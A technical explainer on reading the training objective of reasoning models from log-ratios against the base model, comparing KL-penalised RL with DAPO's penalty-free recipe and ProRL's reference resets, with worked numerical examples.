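# Reading objectives from reasoning models trained with no reference penalty

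## The log-ratio and the reward under a reference penalty

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a grade called the reward, and an optimiser makes high-reward responses more probable. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Developers can release a trained model without releasing the reward used to train it, in which case anyone who wants to know the training objective has to infer it from the model.

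The best-understood way to read a model's objective is to compare the trained model with the base model, which is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. The log-ratio of a response to a given prompt is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the base model. A positive log-ratio means that training made the response more probable. If training included a penalty for moving away from the base model, and ran to completion, the reward can be recovered from the log-ratios, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof of this result fails for the many reasoning models trained with recipes that have no such penalty, such as the widely used DAPO, or that replace the reference model partway through, such as ProRL. It is not settled what the log-ratio measures in those models. Each of the current answers uses something from the penalised case, so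 that case comes first.

### Policies, verifiers and advantages

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) works with complete sequences rather than individual tokens, which keeps the algebra short.

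*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) compares the two main sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and its score is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether the code passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes both kinds of check. The model writes its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a rule can find it, and a compiler runs its code against prepared test cases. The verifier's score is usually 1 for correct and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess scores higher than a sound argument with a slip in the last line.

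The optimiser in many of these recipes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the current policy writes a group of responses, the verifier scores them, and GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

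Suppose 4 responses in a group of 16 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26. If all 16 score the same, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the reward part of the update. Every token in a response receives the response's advantage, and the update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by a set fraction since the last sampling round.

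Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

### The penalty and its optimum

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Fix a prompt, and write p(y) for the policy's probability of response y and q(y) for the probability under a reference policy, often the base model itself. Then

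KL(p‖q) = sum over y of p(y) · log[p(y)/q(y)]

The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over responses sampled from p. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

The penalised objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence:

maximise: sum over y of p(y) · r(y) − β · KL(p‖q)

The coefficient β determines how much extra reward a policy needs to offset the penalty for moving a given distance from the reference. RLHF and RLVR can share this objective and differ only in where the reward r comes from.

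*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a compact derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add that constraint with a multiplier λ and set the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log[p(y)/q(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranged, log p(y) equals log q(y) + r(y)/β plus a term that is the same for every response. Exponentiating and normalising gives the best policy, here t(y):

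t(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = sum over y of q(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This is the tilted posterior, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The base model, which is also the reference, gives probability 0.5 to W, which is wrong, 0.3 to A, which is correct, and 0.2 to B, which is also correct. The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 1. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of A and B by e, about 2.718, and leaves W unchanged, which gives 0.5 for W, 0.815 for A and 0.544 for B. These sum to Z = 1.859. Dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities, about 0.269 for W, 0.439 for A and 0.292 for B. A is still one and a half times as probable as B, because the two earn the same reward and changing their ratio would only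 increase the penalty.

### From the optimum back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the tilted posterior and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log[t(y)/q(y)] + β · log Z

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) built a training method on this identity. The method learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. Each comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the Z term cancels and the method needs no separate reward model. An auditor of a finished model can use the same identity in the other direction. In the example, the log-ratio is −0.620 for W and +0.380 for both A and B. The log-ratios of A and W differ by exactly 1, which is the true difference in reward.

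The individual values are less informative. Z depends on the prompt, and computing it requires a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible for a real model. Even unlimited computation would not recover the rewards from the policy, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the example, a reward of 5 for a wrong answer and 6 for a correct one gives the same optimum. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the same evidence equally well the feasible set. Here the feasible set contains every reward with the right differences between responses to the same prompt.

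This causes a practical problem when someone compares log-ratios across prompts. With β = 1 and the same 0-or-1 reward, a correct response earns a reward of 1 on any prompt, but its log-ratio depends on the prompt's difficulty. The log-ratio is about 0.07 on an easy prompt where the base model is already correct 90% of the time, and about 0.98 on a hard prompt where it is correct 1% of the time.

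To use the identity on a real model, an auditor needs a known and fixed reference, a known β, and a policy that has converged.

Misidentifying the reference is the most damaging mistake, because using another model q′ in place of q adds β · log[q(y)/q′(y)] to the apparent reward. This error varies between responses and can reverse how the responses rank. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its developers replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps during R1-Zero's 10,400-step training run, so the original base model stopped being the reference early on.

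A wrong value of β is a less serious error, since it scales all the reward differences by the same factor and keeps their order. GRPO complicates this because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the effective weight of divergence relative to reward varies from prompt to prompt even when β is constant.

Convergence is the hardest assumption to grant. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. With a raw reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.04, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response over a wrong one by e²⁵, about 72 billion. With β = 0.001 the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰. A real run seems unlikely to get anywhere near that. There is also little pressure to get there. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy falls short of the best attainable objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilted posterior.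 At β = 0.001, a policy 10 units of divergence away from the optimum loses only 0.01 of reward. GRPO and its relatives also optimise surrogates that only approximate the penalised objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes.

Stopping training early shrinks the signal. If training in the three-response example halts at probabilities of 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24, the log-ratios of A and W differ by 0.41 instead of 1. The sign is still right, but the identity does not guarantee this for a policy that has not converged.

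### Three readings once the penalty is gone

Setting β to zero changes the optimum. Korbak and colleagues show that an optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, and that every way of dividing the probability among them gives the same expected reward. In the example, W's probability falls to zero, and A and B can split the total as 0.6 and 0.4 or as 0.99 and 0.01, with an expected reward of 1 either way. With the second split, the log-ratio of B is −3.0, although B is correct.

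*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the path of training, using a differential equation for the share of bad responses under a noisy verifier. The share settles at a single stable value strictly between 0 and 1 for any positive penalty coefficient β, but goes to either 0 or 1 without the penalty.

So the reward alone no longer fixes the log-ratios. Researchers' accounts of what they measure instead come down to distance, sharpening or reward.

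On the distance reading, a log-ratio measures how much training changed the probability of a response, but not why. This is the least ambitious reading, and it follows almost directly from the definition of KL divergence as an average of log-ratios. If it is right, log-ratios should be large wherever the outputs changed for any reason, including formatting and style, and should grow as training moves the policy further from the reference. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) favour a reward reading in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, but they accept part of this view, warning that generic differences between the two distributions dominate the log-ratio when the reference is too distant from the trained model.

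*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) defines sharpening as reweighting a distribution so that what was already likely becomes more so. Tomihari and Sato (2026) make this exact in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. If the reward for a response is its log-probability under the base model, the tilted posterior is the base distribution raised to the power α = 1 + 1/β and renormalised. The log-ratio is then (α − 1) times the base log-probability, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Plotted against base log-probability, the log-ratios should fall on a straight line with a positive slope, and correctness should make no difference once base probability is known.

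On the reward reading, the log-ratio still ranks responses by what the training rewarded. This reading predicts that A and B gain on W even though W was the most likely response at the start, and in its strict form that A and B gain equally. Oh and colleagues make the most developed case for it. They prove that under a reference penalty, β times the log-ratio of each token equals the optimal advantage. They argue that clipping can replace the penalty because the KL divergence cannot exceed roughly ε²/2 if every probability stays within a fraction ε of its reference value. The weakness in this argument is that GRPO's clipped ratio compares the policy with the version that wrote the latest batch of responses. The bound is therefore reset with each batch and does not keep the policy near the base model over thousands of steps.

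Sharpening and reward can also act together. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, write down the combined optimum, in which the base distribution is both raised to a power and tilted by the reward. Its log-ratio is a sum of two terms, one linear in base log-probability and one linear in reward. For the three responses, with α = 2 and β = 1, the log-ratios are:

| Response | Base probability | Reward only | Sharpening only | Both |
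|---|---|---|---|---|
| W (wrong) | 0.5 | −0.62 | +0.27 | −0.19 |
| A (correct) | 0.3 | +0.38 | −0.24 | +0.30 |
| B (correct) | 0.2 | +0.38 | −0.64 | −0.10 |

In the last column B is correct and still loses probability.

Accuracy figures cannot easily distinguish these accounts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that average performance rises whether training uncovers rare successes or concentrates on solutions the base model already produced readily. *DeepSeekMath* gave an early hint of such concentration when it reported that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of majority votes over several attempts, but not the chance that at least one was correct.

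Later experiments are evidence against sharpening as the full explanation. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with the base model's own log-probability as the reward and no penalty. Accuracy on the Math-500 benchmark reached 63.5% at the best checkpoint and then fell to 19.6%, largely because shorter responses tend to have higher likelihood. Training on correctness ended at 66.9%. Rewarding log-probability alone is an extreme form of sharpening, so the result does not rule out milder sharpening in ordinary RLVR.

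Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested the straight-line prediction on small models that solve chess puzzles. They regressed the log-probabilities of moves after reinforcement learning on those before it, centring both for each board position. After 750 steps the slope was 1.13, which indicates mild sharpening, and R² was 0.56. Even this R² overstates the support for the hypothesis, because an unchanged policy would fit perfectly with a slope of 1. A better test is to sharpen the earlier policy with the best single exponent, which removed 17% of the divergence between the two policies. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the earlier policy already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves that the earlier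 policy had favoured.

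## DAPO, trained with no reference penalty

DAPO is a reinforcement-learning recipe that the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in March 2025 with its code and data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from near 0% to 50%, compared with 30% in their initial run with GRPO. Many later recipes borrow parts of DAPO, including its lack of any penalty for diverging from the base model.

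### The objective, term by term

For each question the current policy writes a group of responses, 16 in the published run. DAPO then maximises

(1 / number of tokens in the group) · sum over all tokens of min[ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · A]

ρ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. A is the response's advantage, which DAPO computes as GRPO does. The verifier's score is +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, but this alone doesn't change the advantage, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling. The expression doesn't include the base model, which is only the starting point for training.

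The "clip" term limits how much the objective rewards changes in a token's probability. The objective stops increasing once ρ rises above 1.28 for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for a token with a negative one. GRPO normally uses 0.8 and 1.2. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit because the usual one restricts rare tokens. Under the usual limit, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in a round, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted because its nominal ceiling, 1.08, is above the maximum possible probability. The higher limit lets the rare token reach 0.0128, and in their runs it slowed entropy collapse, a steep fall in the randomness of the model's outputs. *BandPO* (2026) argues that any fixed limit has the same defect, since it still clips rare tokens early and leaves likely ones unconstrained.

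When the model's sampled answers to a question are all correct or all wrong, every advantage in that group is zero. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards these groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. This raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain in the published ablation.

DAPO's token-level loss divides by the total number of tokens, so every token has equal weight and longer responses count for more. GRPO averages within each response first, which gives every response equal weight. *DCPO* (2025) gives an example with two responses, one of 500 tokens with an advantage of 1 and one of 1,500 tokens with an advantage of 0.5. Under DAPO they contribute 0.25 and 0.375, so the response with the lower advantage has more influence.

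The overlong penalty changes the reward itself. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens get no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly to −1 at 20,480 tokens, the maximum length, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

Yu and colleagues leave out the KL penalty because they consider it unnecessary when training for long reasoning. They write that RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour without taking it far from where it began, whereas in training for long reasoning "the model distribution can diverge significantly from the initial model". This explains why they dropped the penalty, but it is not evidence that dropping it helps. Their ablation adds five changes one at a time to take GRPO from 30% to 50%, and removing the penalty is not one of them.

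### Other recipes

By the end of 2025, omitting the KL term was ordinary. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its fully open models, calls this "a common practice" and cites DAPO, GLM-4.5 and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. It adds that removing the term permits freer updates and did not destabilise training. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) also followed DAPO in dropping the term. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization before reinforcement learning, so the right base model for a log-ratio is the checkpoint after those two stages, not the pretrained model named "Base".

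Some developers drop the penalty to save memory, since computing it requires a second copy of the model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that the policy and a reference model would not fit together on the two H100 processors available. *R3L* (2026) also cites the memory saving, although its GRPO comparison runs keep the penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) includes a penalty in its objective but sets the coefficient to zero. NVIDIA's olympiad system, which reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with 30 of 42 points, also uses dynamic sampling. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an entropy control in the system's training but mentions no KL term.

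Training without a reference penalty is not universal, so an auditor cannot infer it from a model's release date. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) keeps a penalty towards a fixed reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when the only reward came at the end of a task, with errors increasing over training. However, its models were trained from scratch, and its penalty was towards the policy that had generated the latest responses. That kind of penalty stabilises each round of training but does not keep the model close to its starting point.

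### How far clipping lets a policy move

Clipping has the same limitation, because DAPO replaces the policy in the denominator of ρ at the start of every round. Call the base model π₀ and the policy after round k πₖ. For a given token in a given context,

log(πₖ/π₀) = log(π₁/π₀) + log(π₂/π₁) + … + log(πₖ/πₖ₋₁)

Clipping applies to each round separately, so the allowed changes add up in the log-ratio and multiply in the probability. The upper limit of 1.28 lets the log-ratio rise by about 0.25 per round (ln 1.28 = 0.247). After 10 rounds at the limit, the log-ratio is 2.47 and the token is almost 12 times as probable. Eighteen rounds would take a token from 1% to 85%. DAPO's learning-rate warm-up alone lasts 20 rounds. Few tokens will move by the maximum every round, but runs are long. Olmo 3 tracked trial runs for 500 to 1,000 steps to compare datasets.

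The effect is larger still over a whole response, because its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. In a response of 10,000 tokens, an average drift of 0.01 per token gives a log-ratio of 100.

Ratios can also move past the limit of 0.25 per round. Clipping removes a token's contribution to the update once the token passes the limit, but it doesn't pull the token back. Updates from other tokens, which share the same parameters, can push it further out, and so can momentum, the part of an optimiser's step that carries over from earlier steps. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved that this happens whenever the overall update points in the direction the clipped token was already moving. Across a million samples from standard benchmark tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. With an upper limit of 1.2, ratios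 exceeded 4 on almost all the tasks. These experiments used PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, and did not involve language models, so the numbers may not apply here, though the mechanism does. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) also identifies the lack of a force pulling ratios back.

Clipping can do little in DAPO because each response is used in only one update per round. A round yields 512 × 16 = 8,192 responses, which DAPO divides among 16 updates of 512 responses each. Before a response's update, only training on other responses can have changed its tokens' probabilities, and after that update clipping does not check them again until the next round. In the first update every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping does nothing. Du and colleagues point out that in fully on-policy training, where each batch supports only one update, clipping never acts.

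DAPO also places no check on tokens that the policy did not sample. Wang, He and colleagues showed that the sampled token's ratio can stay within its limits while the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite, because some other token has lost all its probability. The divergence is bounded if the ratio of every possible token stays within the limits. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) gives the bound as −log(1 − ε), or 0.22 for a lower limit of 0.8, but notes that clipping does not guarantee this condition in practice. Even when the condition holds, the bound applies to only one round.

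### Many policies earn full reward

Without a reference penalty, the reward does not determine how the policy divides probability among correct responses. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that changing the advantage formula does not determine this division either. With 0-or-1 rewards and a sufficiently flexible model, every objective that increases with the success rate has the same optimal policies.

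In the three-response example, the base model gives 0.5 to the wrong response W, 0.3 to the correct response A and 0.2 to the correct response B. Three policies that earn full reward are:

| Final policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model conditioned on correctness | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Collapsed on A | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | −∞ | 1.20 |
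| Collapsed on B | 0 | 1 | −∞ | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Conditioning on correctness means deleting W and rescaling the rest. The resulting policy is the closest full-reward policy to the base model, and the tilted posterior approaches it as β goes to zero. A very small penalty would therefore select it, given unlimited training. When β is exactly zero, the objective is no higher for this policy than for either collapsed policy. An auditor who read the last row as a reward would conclude that training had punished A, a correct answer.

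Even in the first row, the size of the log-ratio depends on the prompt's difficulty, as it does under a penalty. Both log-ratios equal the negative log of the base model's success rate, here −log 0.5. They would be 0.11 at a success rate of 90% and 4.6 at 1%.

### One step of plain gradient ascent

If the objective does not choose among these policies, the path of training has to. The simplest case gives each response its own adjustable score, or logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates and normalises them. Let J be the expected reward. One gradient step at rate α changes the logit of response y by

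α · p(y) · (r(y) − J)

In the example, J is 0.5. The logit of A changes by 0.3 × 0.5α = +0.15α, that of B by 0.2 × 0.5α = +0.10α, and that of W by 0.5 × (−0.5α) = −0.25α. Renormalising adds 0.06α to each log-probability, so for a small step the log-ratios are +0.21α for A, +0.16α for B and −0.19α for W. A's log-ratio is about 30% larger than B's, although both earned the same reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5 here, and this doubles all of these numbers without changing their proportions.

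The step multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, so its effect falls somewhere between the reward and sharpening readings. W loses probability even though it was the most likely response, as the reward reading predicts, but the more likely of the correct responses gains more, as the sharpening reading predicts. The weighting also nearly erases the signal for rare responses. Suppose the model also had a correct response and a wrong one, each with probability 0.001. Their logits would move by +0.0005α and −0.0005α, and after renormalisation both would have a log-ratio of about +0.06α. The wrong one gains probability because W has lost so much. A mirror-descent step, covered in a later section, omits the weighting and would raise A and B equally.

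As the step is repeated, the difference between the log-ratios of A and B grows at a rate of α(p(A) − p(B))(1 − J), so A's lead reinforces itself until the wrong answers are gone. *Rate or Fate?* analyses an idealised version of GRPO and finds that the correct response with the highest initial probability eventually gets all the probability, unless there is an exact tie. In that idealised version, training in the example ends with all the probability on A.

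Sampling only a few responses adds another distortion. Suppose training has reached probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.2 for W, and the next group contains A and W but not B. The update raises A's logit by c and lowers W's by the same amount. To first order, the total probability of a correct answer rises by 0.28c, but B's probability falls by 0.08c. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) derive the general condition for such losses and the chance that a group produces an update while missing a particular kind of correct response. By their formula, that chance is 72% with groups of 16, for a kind with probability 2% on a prompt the model solves half the time. They also tested a correction that gives less weight to groups with many successes. With DAPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and groups of 8, it raised the chance of solving a mathematics problem at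 least once in 256 attempts from 69.3% to 72.5%. The gain fits this account, although the correction also changes which prompts training favours.

A real language model shares its parameters across responses and prompts, rather than having a separate logit for each response. Most recipes also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales every parameter's step. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, show that this rescaling changes how training affects tokens the policy never samples. Under plain gradient ascent, such a token barely moves, because its step is proportional to its tiny probability. Under Adam, all such tokens move by about the same amount, in a direction that depends on whether the batch's advantages sum to a positive or a negative number. The plain calculation therefore proves that equal rewards need not give equal log-ratios, but it doesn't predict the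 log-ratios in a trained model.

### Length and prompts without a signal

DAPO's overlong penalty enters the log-ratio along with correctness. Take a group with eight correct and eight wrong responses, all short, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. If one of the correct responses had run to 18,432 tokens, its reward would be 0.5 and its advantage 0.54, while the other correct responses would get 1.06. Training would then push up the long response's tokens about half as hard as those of the other correct responses. This supports the reward reading, because length was part of the reward, but an auditor who assumed that the verifier checked only the answer would misread the difference. The token-level loss also gives long responses more weight, whether their advantage is positive or negative, and this effect is not part of the reward.

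DAPO provides no reward signal on prompts that the model always or never solves. With groups of 16, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time yields no correct response 85% of the time, and DAPO then discards the group. A reference penalty would still act on such a prompt by pulling the policy back towards the base model. If every response earned the same reward, the optimal log-ratio between the policy and the base model would be zero under that penalty, but DAPO has no term that keeps it at zero.

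The log-ratios on these prompts still change, because training on other prompts updates the shared parameters. Decugis and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on software-engineering tasks. Its success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.74 on the training tasks and from 0.44 to 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark not used in training. They conclude that most of a prompt's improvement comes from updates on other prompts. A large log-ratio on a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt itself was ever rewarded, or even used in training.

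### What group-normalised training maximises

Davis and Recht also asked what these algorithms optimise along the way. With 0-or-1 rewards, they show, each of several common methods climbs some increasing function of p, now standing for the model's success rate on a prompt. REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient method, climbs p itself. Fine-tuning on the correct samples alone climbs approximately log p. For GRPO, assume that the group mean and standard deviation are exact. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is the gradient of p divided by √(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of

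2 · arcsin(√p)

The slope of each function is the weight that training gives to a small improvement on a prompt:

| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives about five times as much weight to a small improvement on a prompt the model solves 1% or 99% of the time as on one it solves 50% of the time. Small groups reduce this difference, as does the constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Olmo 3, Aryabhata 2 and Dr. GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so they optimize the success rate p itself. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these other functions to p.

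DAPO still divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the arcsine objective roughly describes it. Dynamic sampling does not change this objective, because the groups it discards would have contributed nothing, but it makes the average step larger. The token-level loss and the overlong penalty break the derivation, which requires each response's weight to depend only on the rewards in its group, not on length.

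The choice of function affects comparisons between prompts. When training with a reference penalty has converged and the reward is 0 or 1, the log-odds of success rise by 1/β on every prompt, so a plot of log-odds after training against log-odds before has a slope of exactly 1. Decugis and colleagues fitted this line for their software-engineering runs and found a slope of 1.23 with Dr. GRPO's advantage, close to the 1.19 their theory predicted. Prompts that were easier before training gained more. Two advantage formulas that favour hard prompts gave slopes of about 1 or slightly less. The same verifier scored the responses in all of these runs, so the differences in slope came from the advantage formula, not the reward.

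## ProRL and training that resets its reference

ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) is NVIDIA's recipe for training small reasoning models over thousands of steps. Unlike DAPO, it keeps a reference penalty, but it occasionally replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained, which is called a reference reset. After the first reset, the penalty no longer measures distance from the base model, and the log-ratio to the base model accumulates over several stages, each with its own reference. In the ideal case, this log-ratio is the sum of the rewards from all the stages, and an auditor who has only the first and last models cannot separate them.

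### The first ProRL run

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the first version, describes a run that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is therefore the right base model for a log-ratio here. DeepSeek had already trained this 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate its larger reasoning models. NVIDIA then trained it on about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming problems and 10,000 tests of instruction following. Mathematics and science answers earn 0 or 1. The other tasks give partial credit. For example, a program earns the fraction of test cases it passes.

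NVIDIA trained the model using GRPO with DAPO's dynamic sampling and a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.4. It set the penalty coefficient β to 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek-R1's. NVIDIA defends the penalty on the grounds that arguments for dropping it often concern pretrained models with no fine-tuning, whereas its starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning. In NVIDIA's comparison, the small penalty reduced entropy collapse, but so did DAPO's higher clipping limit and an adaptive bonus for randomness.

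NVIDIA gives two reasons for resetting the reference. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the KL term can dominate the loss and shrink the updates. Long runs also became unstable. When NVIDIA extended the first run with the same settings, validation scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell sharply. In other cases progress stalled while the KL divergence jumped. NVIDIA responded with a "hard reset", which replaces the reference with a recent policy and clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients. If the new reference is the current policy, the divergence returns to zero and the penalty initially has no effect on the updates.

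NVIDIA trained the model in eight consecutive runs and changed more than the reference between them. Run 1 left out instruction-following data, and run 2 continued with the same setup after a reset. Run 3 added it. Runs 4 and 5 penalised responses that failed to end properly, because the model had begun to repeat its answers without stopping. Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of responses per prompt to 32 and included two resets. Run 8 went back to 16 responses and doubled the context window to 16,000 tokens.

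*Scaling Up RL* reports average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box instead of the tags the puzzle prompts required, and so failed even easy arithmetic. Log-ratios on these puzzles would reflect the new tags as well as any better reasoning.

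These results don't isolate the effect of moving the reference, since a hard reset also clears the optimiser's state and often coincided with new data or rewards. Staged training also may not be necessary. With a single stage and fixed settings, *JustRL* steadily improved the same starting model's mathematics for more than 4,000 steps, although it did not cover ProRL's other tasks. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that resets can keep training from stalling in simplified settings.

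### ProRL v2 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) announced ProRL v2 in August. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, training ran for 3,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for the first version. ProRL v2 resets the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or when the KL divergence spikes or validation scores stall, but keeps the optimiser's state. On the regular schedule, 3,000 steps have 6 to 15 stages.

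The second version also computes advantages differently, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the prompt's group. The reference penalty therefore has the same effective weight relative to the reward for every prompt in a batch, though that weight still changes from batch to batch. A length penalty is switched on and off during training, for example on for 100 updates and off for 500.

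In *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, NVIDIA gives average scores for these models and for BroRL, a follow-up recipe that samples 512 responses per prompt instead of 16:

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 2,000 steps | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| ProRL v2, 3,000 steps | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL v2 plus 535 more steps | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
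| ProRL v2 plus 419 BroRL steps | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

The extra 535 ProRL steps added less than a point in each column, and the mathematics and puzzle scores had been slightly higher 310 steps earlier. Log-ratios to the base model can keep growing through such a plateau, because the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from its latest reference. NVIDIA presents ProRL's gains as evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities its base model lacks, but other researchers dispute this.

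DeepSeek-R1-Zero replaced its reference every 400 steps, which divides its run into 26 stages. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each step is one update on 512 responses, so a stage covers 204,800 responses. For ProRL v2, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 512 prompts per step with 16 responses each, so its reset interval of 200 to 500 steps covers between 1.6 and 4.1 million responses. For the same number of responses, R1-Zero replaced its reference 8 to 20 times as often.

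### The composition rule

The identity for a fixed reference extends to resets if every stage reaches its optimum. Write π₀ for the base model and πₖ for the policy at the end of stage k, which has reward rₖ and penalty coefficient βₖ. The reference during stage k is πₖ₋₁, so the optimum is the tilted posterior

πₖ(y) = πₖ₋₁(y) · exp(rₖ(y)/βₖ) / Zₖ

Taking logarithms gives the log-ratio for one stage:

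log[πₖ(y)/πₖ₋₁(y)] = rₖ(y)/βₖ − log Zₖ

Adding these equations over n stages cancels every policy except the first and the last:

log[πₙ(y)/π₀(y)] = r₁(y)/β₁ + … + rₙ(y)/βₙ − (log Z₁ + … + log Zₙ)

The log-ratio to the base model is the sum over stages of each stage's reward divided by its β, up to Z terms that are constant for each prompt.

When all stages share the same reward and β, n stages have the same optimum as a single stage with coefficient β/n. With R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, 26 converged stages would be equivalent to one stage at about 0.00004. In this ideal case, resets weaken the penalty towards the base model without removing it. Two correct responses with equal rewards in every stage would keep their original relative probabilities, which DAPO's objective does not guarantee. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) found a related accumulation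 in reinforcement learning more generally, where KL regularisation implicitly averages the estimated values of actions.

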